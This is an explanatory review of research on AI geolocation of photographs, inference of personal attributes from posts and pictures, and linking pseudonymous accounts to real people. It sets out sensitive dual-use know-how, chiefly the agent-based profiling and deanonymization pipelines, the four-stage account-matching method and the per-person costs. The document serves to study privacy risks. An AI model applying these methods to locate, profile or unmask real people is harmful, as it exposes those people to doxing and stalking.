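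Scott Alexander set o3 harder problems in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. One picture came from Street View, and the others were his own old photographs, which were not online. He removed the metadata, flipped every picture left to right to make it harder to match with Street View, and gave o3 a long set of instructions that Piper had written to improve its guesses.

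| Photograph | o3's first guess | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Featureless plain in New Mexico, near Texas | Llano Estacado, the plain on the border of the two states | Right region; its exact point was about 180 km off |
| Rocks and a homemade flag above Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep | Right |
| Student's room in California | A university in Ohio | Wrong |
| Close-up of a lawn in Michigan | Pacific Northwest | Wrong |
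| Close-up of the Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges | Wrong; the Mekong was its fourth guess |
| Alexander's old house in Michigan | A suburb of Minneapolis | Wrong |

The last photograph matters most for privacy, though Alexander was more struck by the first two. It showed a home and contained far more detail than a bare plain, yet o3 placed it in the wrong state. o3 was also too confident, giving a 70% chance to the Minneapolis area and only about 10% to Michigan, where the home was, and neighbouring Ontario combined.

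Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* (Astral Codex Ten) collects results that readers sent in. One reader found that o3 sometimes got even the country wrong for streets in Siberia when no flag or Russian writing was visible. Another gave it mountains in Kyrgyzstan, which it placed in Colorado. The most thorough reader tested ten photographs. o3 came within about 3 km on four of them, two only after a follow-up question. It was more than 3,500 km off on three others, including one from central Illinois that it placed in Japan. The median error was about 255 km, close to what Jay and colleagues had measured for o1 and GPT-4o.

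The four successes were in Jerusalem, at a Costa Rican beach resort, at a historic fort in Maryland and among the old car factories of Detroit. The reader concluded that o3 was accurate at tourist destinations, which people photograph a lot. Alexander thought this was the best rule he had seen. It fits his own results, since the trail past Gorak Shep leads to Everest base camp. It also held when he tried two more mountains, as o3 recognised a vague picture of Mount Fuji but not one of Mount Olympus. The same pattern would be expected if o3's accuracy depended on how often a place appears in captions.

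o3 may have guessed Nepal from knowing where people take photographs, without recognising the rocks. A reader pointed out that somebody who photographs a flag they have planted among high, bare rocks is quite likely to be near Everest. Alexander replied that o3's working dealt specifically with the trail, which he thought more accurate than just guessing Everest. The explanation makes little difference to the person in the picture, since a good guess about where people go reveals the location just as well.

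### Photographs that people might post

Tests on street scenes and mountains reveal little about how well models can locate selfies. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs with iPhones in six parts of California, from Sacramento to San Diego. Some showed a person in a public place, some a private home, and some a person at home. They asked 13 models where each picture was taken, and gave the same task to 268 people who could search the web but had little experience of geolocation.

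The researchers counted a guess as precise if it fell within 564 metres of the true location, because California law treats location data that accurate as sensitive personal information.

| | Gave a usable address | Within 564 m (of all photographs) | Median error when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| o3 | 80.8% | 14.7% | 5.5 km |
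| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 13.8% | 6.1 km |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 6.0% | 0.4 km |
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 6.0% | 37.2 km |

With three guesses instead of one, o3 reached 20.1% and GPT-5 reached 22.0%.

GPT-4o looks weak in the second column and strong in the third because it rarely answered. Nearly half of the answers it did give were within 564 metres. Its low answer rate also hid some of its ability. When Luo and colleagues had it describe the visual clues before answering, it gave an address for 74% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered, and was within 564 metres on 11.6% of them.

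To compare models that answer at different rates, Luo and colleagues combined the answer rate and the errors into one score:

score = 100 × [H + v · log₂(A / (π · m · a))]

Here v is the share of photographs for which the model gave a usable address, m is the median error, a is the mean error, and A is the land area of the Earth. π · m · a is roughly the area that somebody would still have to search, so the logarithm measures, in bits, how far the model has narrowed down the location. H depends only on v and is never more than 1 bit.

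For o3 the remaining area is about 233 km², or about 1/640,000 of the world's land, which gives 19.3 bits. Multiplying by o3's answer rate and adding H gives 16.3 bits, which the paper multiplies by 100 and reports as 1,628. The people scored 13.1 bits. When o3 answered, the remaining area was about 70 times smaller than theirs, but it answered less often, which reduced its lead.

Averaged over the models, precise guesses were 11 percentage points less common for pictures of homes than for pictures of people in public, and nearly 3 points less common again when the picture showed a person at home. The models may be less accurate on ordinary snapshots, because the researchers deliberately included house numbers, number plates and other identifying features in some of the scenes, and all the main photographs came from one rich and much-photographed state.

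Luo and colleagues sorted the clues that o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned into 102 categories. Regional styles, architecture, vegetation and light were among the most common. The models also used number plates, street signs and rubbish bins, and their reasoning showed no sign of avoiding the more private clues.

### The pull of the big city

Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, looked at one country outside the English-speaking world, South Korea. Their benchmark, KoreaGEO, has 1,080 pictures. They grouped the country's cities and counties into four clusters by population density and economic output, and took the same number of pictures from each. Seoul formed a cluster by itself.

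Using only the pictures themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro located 15.9% of them to within 1 km, and o3 located 9.9%. They located 42.2% and 38.2% to within 20 km. A quarter of the pictures came from Seoul, so a model that always answered "central Seoul" would get about 25% within 20 km. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open-weight model, did only slightly better, at 28.8%.

In many of their errors, the models placed pictures of medium-sized cities in Seoul, the capital. Wang and colleagues measured this concentration by the entropy of each model's guesses, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pictures that the model placed in city i. Gemini's entropy was 5.06 bits, equivalent to spreading its guesses evenly over 33 cities, while Qwen's was 1.91 bits, equivalent to fewer than four. On average, the ten models placed 37.4% of urban scenes and 13.6% of rural ones within 20 km of the correct location. HyperCLOVA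 X, a Korean company's model, did no better than the leading American ones.

So people who live in small places get some protection, but a caption can remove it. When Wang and colleagues added a caption that mentioned the place or somewhere near it, as people do when they check in on social media, o3's accuracy within 1 km rose from 9.9% to 46.5%. Captions about everyday activities raised it to only 13.9% and made several other models less accurate.

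### Adding an agent

*GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, a program that lets a model choose its own steps and tools. The agent used o3 and could search the web for similar images, crop useful parts of a picture and draw on clues that had worked before. The researchers tested it on 1,000 photographs from Flickr, which they sorted by difficulty according to visible clues such as landmarks and text.

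On the difficult photographs, the agent raised the share placed in the right country from 35.5% to 40.1%, and in the right city from 9.7% to 11.7%. It also halved the rate of "unknown" answers, from 45.8% to 22.6%. Zhang and colleagues rightly present this as an increase in the risk to privacy, but most of the extra answers were wrong. If "unknown" means that the model named no country, the share of photographs placed in the wrong country doubled from about 19% to 37%, and the share of o3's answers that named the right country fell from about 65% to 52%. Somebody using the agent would find a few more people but would also get the wrong country far more often.

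The agent did slightly worse than plain o3 on photographs of moderate difficulty. Image search alone cut the share of these photographs placed in the right country from 60.1% to 50.9%, because similar-looking pictures of other places misled the model. Jay and colleagues had seen the same problem with GPT-4o. Search seems to be most useful when the model has few clues to the location.

### The models of 2026

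Newer models can locate photographs more precisely, and small, cheap ones can do it too. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), an attack that used Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of the test pictures within 1 km, with a median error of 9.2 km. With GPT-5-mini, it placed 17.0% within 1 km, with a median error of 28.9 km. The mean errors were much larger, at 521 km and 1,321 km, because some of each model's guesses were very far off.

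The gap between general models and purpose-built systems has also closed, possibly earlier than the published rankings suggested. A purpose-built system learns from a large collection of photographs with known locations, or searches that collection for a match. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that in four of the five benchmarks it checked, most of the test pictures (98% in the largest benchmark) came from photographers who also had pictures in the collection. One person's photographs tend to share a camera, a style and a region, so a purpose-built system can find the right place by recognising who took the picture.

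Jiang and colleagues removed the test photographers' other pictures from the collections and reran the purpose-built systems. They compared these systems with two general models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which don't use the collections.

| | Street scenes: right country | Flickr photographs: within 1 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 66.4% | 24.3% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 57.9% | 17.2% |
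| Best purpose-built system, usual test | 73.6% | 32.7% |
| Best purpose-built system, photographers removed | 47.8% | 12.1% |

Removing the same number of random street scenes made almost no difference, so the collection's smaller size does not explain why the purpose-built systems did worse. PIGEON, which beat the general models in Jay and colleagues' comparison, was not tested. Still, for locating a stranger's photograph, a general model that anybody can use now looks more dangerous than most specialised tools. GPT-6.1-Sol's scores may understate its ability, because Jiang and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers.

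The general models could have seen the Flickr photographs and their coordinates in training. If they had memorised the coordinates, their guesses should often have been almost exactly right, but each model came within 10 metres on only about 0.5% of the pictures. A purpose-built system whose collection contained about a tenth of the test photographs came that close on 14.4%. The general models are therefore unlikely to have relied on memorised coordinates, although they may still have learned from captions of the same pictures.

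Accuracy also depends on the kind of photograph, as the table's two columns show. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 41.0% of the Flickr pictures within 25 km, but only 15.7% of the street scenes. It placed 7.0% of the street scenes within 1 km, but 274 of those 5,000 pictures had GPS coordinates printed on them. If Gemini read all of the coordinates, they account for almost four-fifths of its guesses within 1 km. OpenAI's 2023 judgement that a model can rarely locate a photograph more precisely than the city is still about right for a random piece of road. It no longer holds for the pictures people choose to take and share, since Gemini placed a quarter of these within a kilometre.

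### Did OpenAI train o3 to do this?

An ability is incidental only if nobody rewarded the model for the task. OpenAI (2025) reports in the o3 system card that it trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, which uses such rewards, but it does not list the tasks. Locating photographs would have been an attractive task because it is hard, a program can mark the answer by measuring a distance, and the web has many photographs with known coordinates. Daniel Kang, one of Alexander's readers, argued on these grounds that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on it. His rule of thumb was that if you can think of a task with an easily checked answer, o3 has probably been trained on it.

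Another user concluded from o3's behaviour that OpenAI had explicitly trained it on GeoGuessr. He sent it five of his own landscape photographs, each with only the unfinished sentence "This picture was taken". In three of the five conversations, o3 treated this as a request for the location. It also paid close attention to soil and vegetation, which matter to GeoGuessr players and to few other people.

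The first reply was that the sentence prompts a location guess, because on the web those words usually come before a place or a date. A second user repeated the trial with the same photographs and again got three location guesses out of five. When he used the words "Here is a picture" instead, he got none. GPT-4o-mini, which was less likely to have had this kind of training, behaved similarly when given the original sentence. The guessing could therefore come from pretraining on captions.

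Those numbers are very small. If the wording made no difference, three guesses in ten conversations would all fall in a given group of five about one time in twelve. The first user then ran a larger trial with o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, using seven wordings, five photographs and five attempts at each combination. The wording mattered a lot, with his original sentence producing the most location guesses and "Here is a picture" among the wordings that produced the fewest. He later suggested another possible explanation, that o3 was writing a caption and worked out the location because that helped.

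These trials show how readily the model starts guessing, not how accurate its guesses are, and a developer could increase either without the other. Alexander's reply to Kang is more relevant. On a public benchmark called DeepGuessr, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as the reasoning models, although they had probably had much less of the training Kang had in mind. The studies found similar results. Two months before o3 came out, GPT-4o's median error on Jay and colleagues' street scenes was close to o1's, and GPT-4.1 was less than one percentage point behind o3 on Luo and colleagues' photographs.

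Most of the ability therefore very likely came from pretraining. OpenAI may also have rewarded o3 for location guesses, which could have made it slightly more accurate or much more inclined to guess. A list of the training tasks would settle whether it did. Comparing o3's scores before and after reinforcement learning, on location and on visual tasks it was not trained for, would nearly settle it. If location improved much more than the rest, deliberate training would be the natural explanation. Outsiders could run a weaker version of this test on an open-weight model by rewarding it for other visual puzzles and checking whether its location guesses improved too.

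It is harder to assume that models released after April 2025 learned to locate photographs without being trained to. Their developers knew that users enjoyed the ability and had several public benchmarks they could train on.

### OpenAI's response

The first page of the o3 system card describes the image and search tools that help the model locate photographs, but the card's image safety evaluations do not include a location test like the one OpenAI had run for GPT-4V. The evaluations cover sexual and self-harm content, the identification of people, and "ungrounded" inferences, meaning conclusions about a person that the picture cannot support. o3 refused every ordinary request to identify a person and 95% of the requests designed to get around its training. A good location guess counts as neither identification nor an ungrounded inference, because it names no one and the picture supports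 it. Location was also not among the three categories of severe risk that OpenAI tracked at the time.

When reporters asked about the trend of guessing photo locations that April, OpenAI said the ability was useful, for example for identifying locations in an emergency. It said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and had safeguards against identifying private people in pictures.

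There are some signs that OpenAI trained its models to withhold locations. In the trials with unfinished sentences, o4-mini was reluctant to name the neighbourhood in a view over some suburban houses, though it had identified the place correctly, and it often noted in its reasoning that it should not give identifying information. But when Luo and colleagues asked o3 directly, it gave an address for four out of five photographs in a set made up largely of private homes and selfies. In May 2025, a month after the craze began, OpenAI publicly demonstrated geospatial uses of its models.

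## Guessing personal facts from ordinary posts and pictures

The clues that place a photograph can also reveal facts about the person who posted it. Attribute inference means guessing facts such as age, job or home town from material that does not state them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre.

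### The Reddit experiment

To test how often this works on real posts, Staab and colleagues used 520 public profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under pseudonyms. The profiles contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. Two of the researchers read the profiles and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, home location and place of birth.

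The labelers also scored each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it had been to work out. Unlike the models, they could use a search engine for the hardest labels and see which forum a comment came from. A forum named after Houston, for example, is a strong clue to where the commenter lives.

The researchers then tested nine models on the 1,066 labels they were reasonably certain of. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the labels and a correct answer among its first three guesses for 95.2%. The labelling had taken 112 hours, worth about $2,250 at $20 an hour, while GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

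GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy covers only the facts that a careful reader could find. The researchers labeled 1,184 of these, little more than a quarter of the 4,160 facts that eight attributes for each of 520 people would give. About a quarter of the labels were in the easiest category, where the writer more or less states the fact, as when a doctoral student mentions having a master's degree. For the five attributes where Staab and colleagues give figures by difficulty, accuracy was 85.0% on the easiest labels and 69.2% on the hardest.

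### Photographs with nobody in them

In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024), the same research group repeated the experiment with photographs from Reddit, most of which showed no people. In one example, GPT-4V recognised a football team's logo on the wall of a student's room and concluded that the student probably lived in Wisconsin.

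The researchers labelled each photograph from the picture alone, then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. GPT-4V got 77.6% of the remaining 554 labels right. It still got 76.4% right where no part of a person was visible.

| Attribute | GPT-4 on comments | GPT-4V on photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | not tested |
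| Relationship status | 91.5% | 69.2% |
| Home location | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Income | 62.5% | 46.3% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable, partly because naming the right country counted as a correct home location in the photograph test. GPT-4V was as precise as the label for only 58.4% of the locations.

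### Newer models and agents

Staab and colleagues gave a model all of a person's comments in one request. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four agents. One plans the next step, one downloads posts, one extracts personal facts, and one merges them into a profile and resolves contradictions. Nobody has to specify which facts to look for. AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 facts about each of 250 very active Reddit users, and more than half were sensitive, such as health problems and family matters. On a set of Twitter accounts, it took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 per person.

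Du and colleagues compared their agents, AutoProfiler, with a single request to the model on SynthPAI, a set of invented users with known attributes. Averaged over eight attributes, the single request scored 77.9% with GPT-4 and 80.3% with GPT-5, while AutoProfiler scored 87.0% and 89.7%. Using the agents raised the score by about 9 points, compared with less than 3 for switching to the newer model.

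*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) later found no such advantage. With GPT-4o on SynthPAI, the single request scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. Khan and colleagues also tested both methods on real Reddit histories from users who displayed their age or sex beside their usernames, after filtering out comments that disclosed these directly. For the 143 users on whom every method finished, the single request was right 94.8% of the time and AutoProfiler 82.2%. The scoring was generous, since any age range containing the right age counted as correct, but the same rules applied to both methods. The ability therefore seems to lie mostly in the model, and someone with a long list of comments may need little more than a model that can read them all at once.

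Results for photographs have also improved. For *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 251 volunteers each supplied ten pictures and reported twelve of their own attributes, including income, health and personality type. A system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.5%, with partial credit for near misses, compared with 75.5% for human judges. These scores probably overstate what an ordinary photo album reveals, because the volunteers had to choose pictures that subtly reflected their attributes.

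In 2023, developers had done little to discourage their models from guessing personal facts. OpenAI's and Meta's models refused none of Staab and colleagues' requests, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. The researchers told all four companies about their findings before publishing. By late 2025, according to *MultiPriv* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 often refused to draw personal conclusions from images, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often.

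### How weak clues add up

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of pictures. With a simple request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.2% when given five pictures of each person and 79.7% when given ten. The facts a model guesses from the pictures can also add up to a more detailed profile of the person.

Identifying one person among 8 billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33, bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. A fact that is true of a share p of people provides log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose the commuter at the hook turn is a nurse, and take round numbers for Melbourne.

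| Fact | Share of people | Bits removed | People left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in Melbourne | 1 in 1,600 | 10.6 | 5,000,000 |
| Exact birth date (365 days × 80 years) | 1 in 29,200 | 14.8 | 171 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 86 |
| Nurse | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | about 1 |

The four facts are not independent, so together they remove less than the 33 bits they would if they were. Suppose nine in ten nurses are women. Learning that a nurse is a woman then removes only log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, because it was already likely. If all nurses are between 20 and 65, the birth date also removes slightly less, 14.0 bits instead of 14.8. The total is then 31.4 bits, which leaves about three women instead of one.

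An unexpected fact removes more uncertainty. Learning that a nurse is a man removes 3.3 bits, compared with the usual 1 for gender. But few nurses are men, so learning a nurse's gender removes only about 0.47 bits on average. Many of the attributes in these studies overlap in the same way. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated invented users for a benchmark and made their income depend on occupation, as it does in life, so someone who has already guessed a user's occupation learns less from their income.

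The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated from US census data that postcode, birth date and gender were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans. With a town or city instead of a postcode, the share was about half, which is the figure Staab and colleagues cite. The postcode figure is so high because birth date and gender divide people into 58,400 groups. In a postcode with 10,000 residents, about 84% would be alone in their group, while in a city the size of Melbourne, each group would have about 86 people.

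Posts seldom reveal an exact birth date, though, and Staab and colleagues counted an age as correct if it was within five years. That age range leaves about 11,000 female nurses in Melbourne. Based on its accuracy on the Reddit comments, GPT-4 would also guess location, age, sex and occupation all correctly for only about 47% of people, assuming its errors were independent.

A few attributes can be enough to identify someone when one of them is unusual or the list of candidates is short. Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn for the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifiable, and for one of them, location, occupation, education and gender narrowed the search to a single match. Language models can also help find the people most at risk of being identified. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for k-anonymity Estimation* (2025) describes how to use them to estimate how many people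 share all the facts that a post's writer has disclosed.

### Labellers, base rates and stereotypes

In the Reddit experiment, a guess counted as right if it matched what the researchers had concluded from the same comments. If they and GPT-4 both wrongly assumed that a writer interested in make-up was a woman, the guess would count as right. Staab and colleagues partly checked their labels by having a second person label about a quarter of the data. The two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels they were both reasonably sure of, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those. This shows that the labels were consistent, but both labellers could have made the same mistakes. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their Reddit data has no ground truth either.

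Tests in which people supply the answers themselves better address the labelling objection. The users in Khan and colleagues' Reddit test had stated their own age or sex, and the scores were still high. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), 14 people rated what a system had inferred about them and mostly found it accurate, with two participants giving 11 of the 13 low ratings. The group was small, however, and people tend to accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves. The objection now seems weak for age and sex, but it is still partly valid for income and personality.

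GPT-4's 97.8% score for guessing the Reddit users' sex is hard to interpret by itself, because a program that always answered "male" would also score well if most of the users were men. Staab and colleagues therefore also tested it on tweets from a collection with equal numbers of men and women, where a constant answer would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 90.2%. The best purpose-built system in a 2018 competition on similar data scored 82.2%, after training on 3,000 labelled authors. A constant answer can't explain the results on home location either, since no single city is common enough.

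In another test, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few facts from the census records of New Yorkers born abroad, such as district, income and job, and asked it to guess another. On all five attributes they tried, it did better than it would have by always guessing the most common answer. This answers the base-rate objection but strengthens the one about stereotypes, because GPT-4 had no personal clues to work from, only its knowledge of which kinds of people tend to live in which districts and do which jobs.

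A formal writing style is much weaker evidence of someone's age than a hook turn is of where they drive. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested whether six models could match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence |
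| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult 90% of the time. When Lee removed the list of ages and asked for an estimate, even Claude Fable 5 came within about three years of the teenager's age only 26% of the time. Three texts are too few to show how common such mistakes are, particularly as one of them goes against the stereotype. But they show that a model can do well on large tests and still be badly wrong about someone who writes unlike their age group. The models' stated confidence was also little help in spotting the errors. It rose slightly with accuracy for Claude Fable 5 but for no other model, and three of the models were more confident when they were wrong.

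Models also invent details about people, which may be a bigger problem than stereotyping. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a person and asked for things like a dating profile or a description of the person's flat. On average, 10.5% of the models' claims rested on stereotypes and another 31.1% had no basis. These tasks encourage invention, so the rates may be lower when someone asks only for a person's age or job.

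Models seem to rely on stereotypes most when they have little other information. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, created Twitter accounts with only 30 posts each and found that models made biased guesses about gender and politics based on names and profile pictures. The bias largely disappeared when they tested the models on 1,384 survey participants who had more active accounts and had reported their own details. People who post little therefore reveal less, but a model is more likely to stereotype them.

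## Linking pseudonymous accounts to real people

A model that has guessed someone's age, job and town from their posts still has to find the person who fits the description. When Du and colleagues tried this for ten Reddit users, they searched LinkedIn by hand. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models for every step, from reading the posts to naming the person.

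### Searching the open web

To check the answers, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn page in their public profile. A model summarised each user's comments into a description of the person and removed the names, usernames, personal websites and code projects that would lead straight to the owner. It kept universities, local businesses, hobbies and the names of colleagues, because searching for any one of these would not find the owner.

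An agent with web search then tried to identify the person in each description. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for almost all the rest, so its recall was 67% and its precision 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 for each correct name.

The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. The researchers hid the names of 25 people who had posted in academic forums under their real names, and the agent identified 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. Of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn page in a software careers forum to get advice on their CVs, it identified 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. Many of the careers posts were about software jobs in general and never mentioned an employer or a project.

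### The Anthropic interviews

The same agent also worked on people whose names the researchers did not know. On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, 125 of them with scientists, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details, but the interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final output.

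Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used these descriptions to look for the scientists' publications. A model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and an agent searched the web for that work. Li checked the most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Some of the six were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a few people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

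Lermen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right. In the other two cases, something in the interview contradicted the academic's public profile. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used an agent built on Google's Gemini and confirmed the identities of six scientists. One of the six had described a research philosophy in almost the same words in the interview and on a public profile. All three groups kept the names secret, so it is unclear how many of their matches overlap. They also had no list of correct answers, so they judged the matches themselves.

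Scientists are easy to identify because they publish detailed accounts of their work. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's dataset, most of whom had other jobs. In the first pass, their agent reported confident matches for 124 interviews, but 60 of these matches were to the dataset itself rather than to a person. After more runs, they accepted 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews, generally requiring the agent to give the same name in at least three runs out of four. Some of the 43 may still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake. However, Wen and Li relied mostly on a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a stronger one might identify more people.

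### Matching two collections of accounts

Lermen and colleagues could not tell how much of the agent's success was due to the language model and how much to the search engine. They therefore designed a second method that does not use the web. It starts with two collections of profiles, such as LinkedIn pages and Hacker News accounts, and looks for pairs that belong to the same person. It has four stages:

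1. A language model reads what each person has written and lists the facts that set them apart, such as a town, a profession or an unusual hobby.
2. Another model converts each list into an embedding, a series of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This makes it quick to find the most similar profiles among many thousands.
3. A language model compares the target with this shortlist of 15 to 100 candidates and picks the best match.
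4. The method gives each match a confidence score and abstains if the score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold increases precision and lowers recall.

Each of the three tests needed pairs of profiles that the researchers knew belonged to the same person. For the LinkedIn test, they used 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn page from Hacker News. They removed the identifying details from these people's Hacker News accounts and mixed the accounts in with about 89,000 others. This test simulates an attacker who knows who someone is and wants to find their pseudonymous account.

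For the other two tests, the researchers split individual Reddit users' histories and treated the parts as separate accounts. The film test used 9,781 people who posted in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones during 2024. The method had to match each person's posts in the main forum with their posts in the smaller ones, using only what they wrote about films. In the time test, it had to match 5,000 people's older comments with their newer ones, after the researchers removed a year of comments in between. They added the newer comments of 5,000 other people as decoys.

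The table shows recall at thresholds where 90% or 99% of matches are correct. The last column gives results for an older matching method that compares tables of attributes without a language model.

| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
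| Reddit, before and after a gap | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The 45.1% figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same measurement. Either figure is far above the roughly 4% the method found using embeddings alone, which are good for producing a shortlist but poor for choosing from it.

The film test was hard because, on average, only 2.5 of the films a person mentioned appeared in both places. Almost half of the people had just one film in common. At 90% precision, the method found 3.1% of the people with one shared film and 48.1% of those with ten or more. An account therefore becomes easier to link as its owner posts more.

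In the time test, much of the improvement came from better confidence scores. The researchers ran a tournament in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and chose the more plausible one. Ranking the matches this way raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%. A tournament needs many targets, so it would help someone unmask a whole forum but not a single critic.

Lermen and colleagues give no cost per target for these three tests. In the LinkedIn test, they saved money by having a cheap model choose from the shortlist, so the expensive one checked at most one match per person.

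### Comparison with the Netflix Prize attack

The older method in the table is based on a well-known attack on Netflix data. Netflix had published 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could usually find the rest.

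Their program scored every record by how well its ratings and dates matched what the attacker knew, and gave more weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best record only if its score was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the second best. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks.

Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried the program on a few dozen users of IMDb, a website where people rate films publicly, and found two of them in the Netflix data. The best-matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next best. One of the two users had rated films on Netflix that suggested his politics and religion, which his public ratings did not reveal.

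The older attack followed the same general plan as the new method, including the rule about when to abstain, but it needed ratings and dates that were already in a table. To apply it to Hacker News, Lermen and colleagues had a language model reduce each account to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. In the time test, it received only a list of the forums each person had posted in, which partly explains its near-zero scores.

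Ko and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving both kinds of method the Netflix ratings themselves. Each method had to find a subscriber among 1,000 from a few ratings and dates that the researchers had made slightly inaccurate. With eight ratings, GPT-5 found 99.0% of the subscribers and the older method found 98.3% to 98.8%, depending on its settings. With only two, GPT-5 found 79.2%, the older method 56.0% to 60.2%, and Claude 4.5 53.3%. So when the data are already in a table, a language model helps little unless there are very few clues. Its larger advantage is that it can find clues in ordinary writing.

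### How false matches grow with the number of candidates

As in face search, false matches increase as the collection grows. Suppose a method accepts the right person 60% of the time and wrongly accepts one unrelated person in every 100,000 comparisons. If it reports every candidate it accepts, the results for 100 targets are:

| Candidates | Right matches | Expected false matches | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
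| 1,000 | 60 | 1 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |

To keep its precision at 98% with a million candidates, the method would need a false-match rate of one in 100 million. Reaching that rate may take only a few extra details about the target. In Narayanan and Shmatikov's analysis, the expected number of false matches is at most N × qᵐ, where N is the number of records, m is the number of details the attacker knows, and q is the chance that an unrelated record fits a randomly chosen detail. If q is one in ten, five details give a rate of one in 100,000, and three more lower it to one in 100 million, which offsets a thousandfold increase in the number of candidates. Real details often overlap, so an attacker may need more than three.

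The method that Lermen and colleagues built returns at most one candidate for each target, and they adjusted the threshold to hold precision steady. A larger pool therefore lowers recall instead. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Many of the correct matches evidently had enough evidence behind them to survive a much stricter threshold. The researchers fitted a line to their results:

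recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

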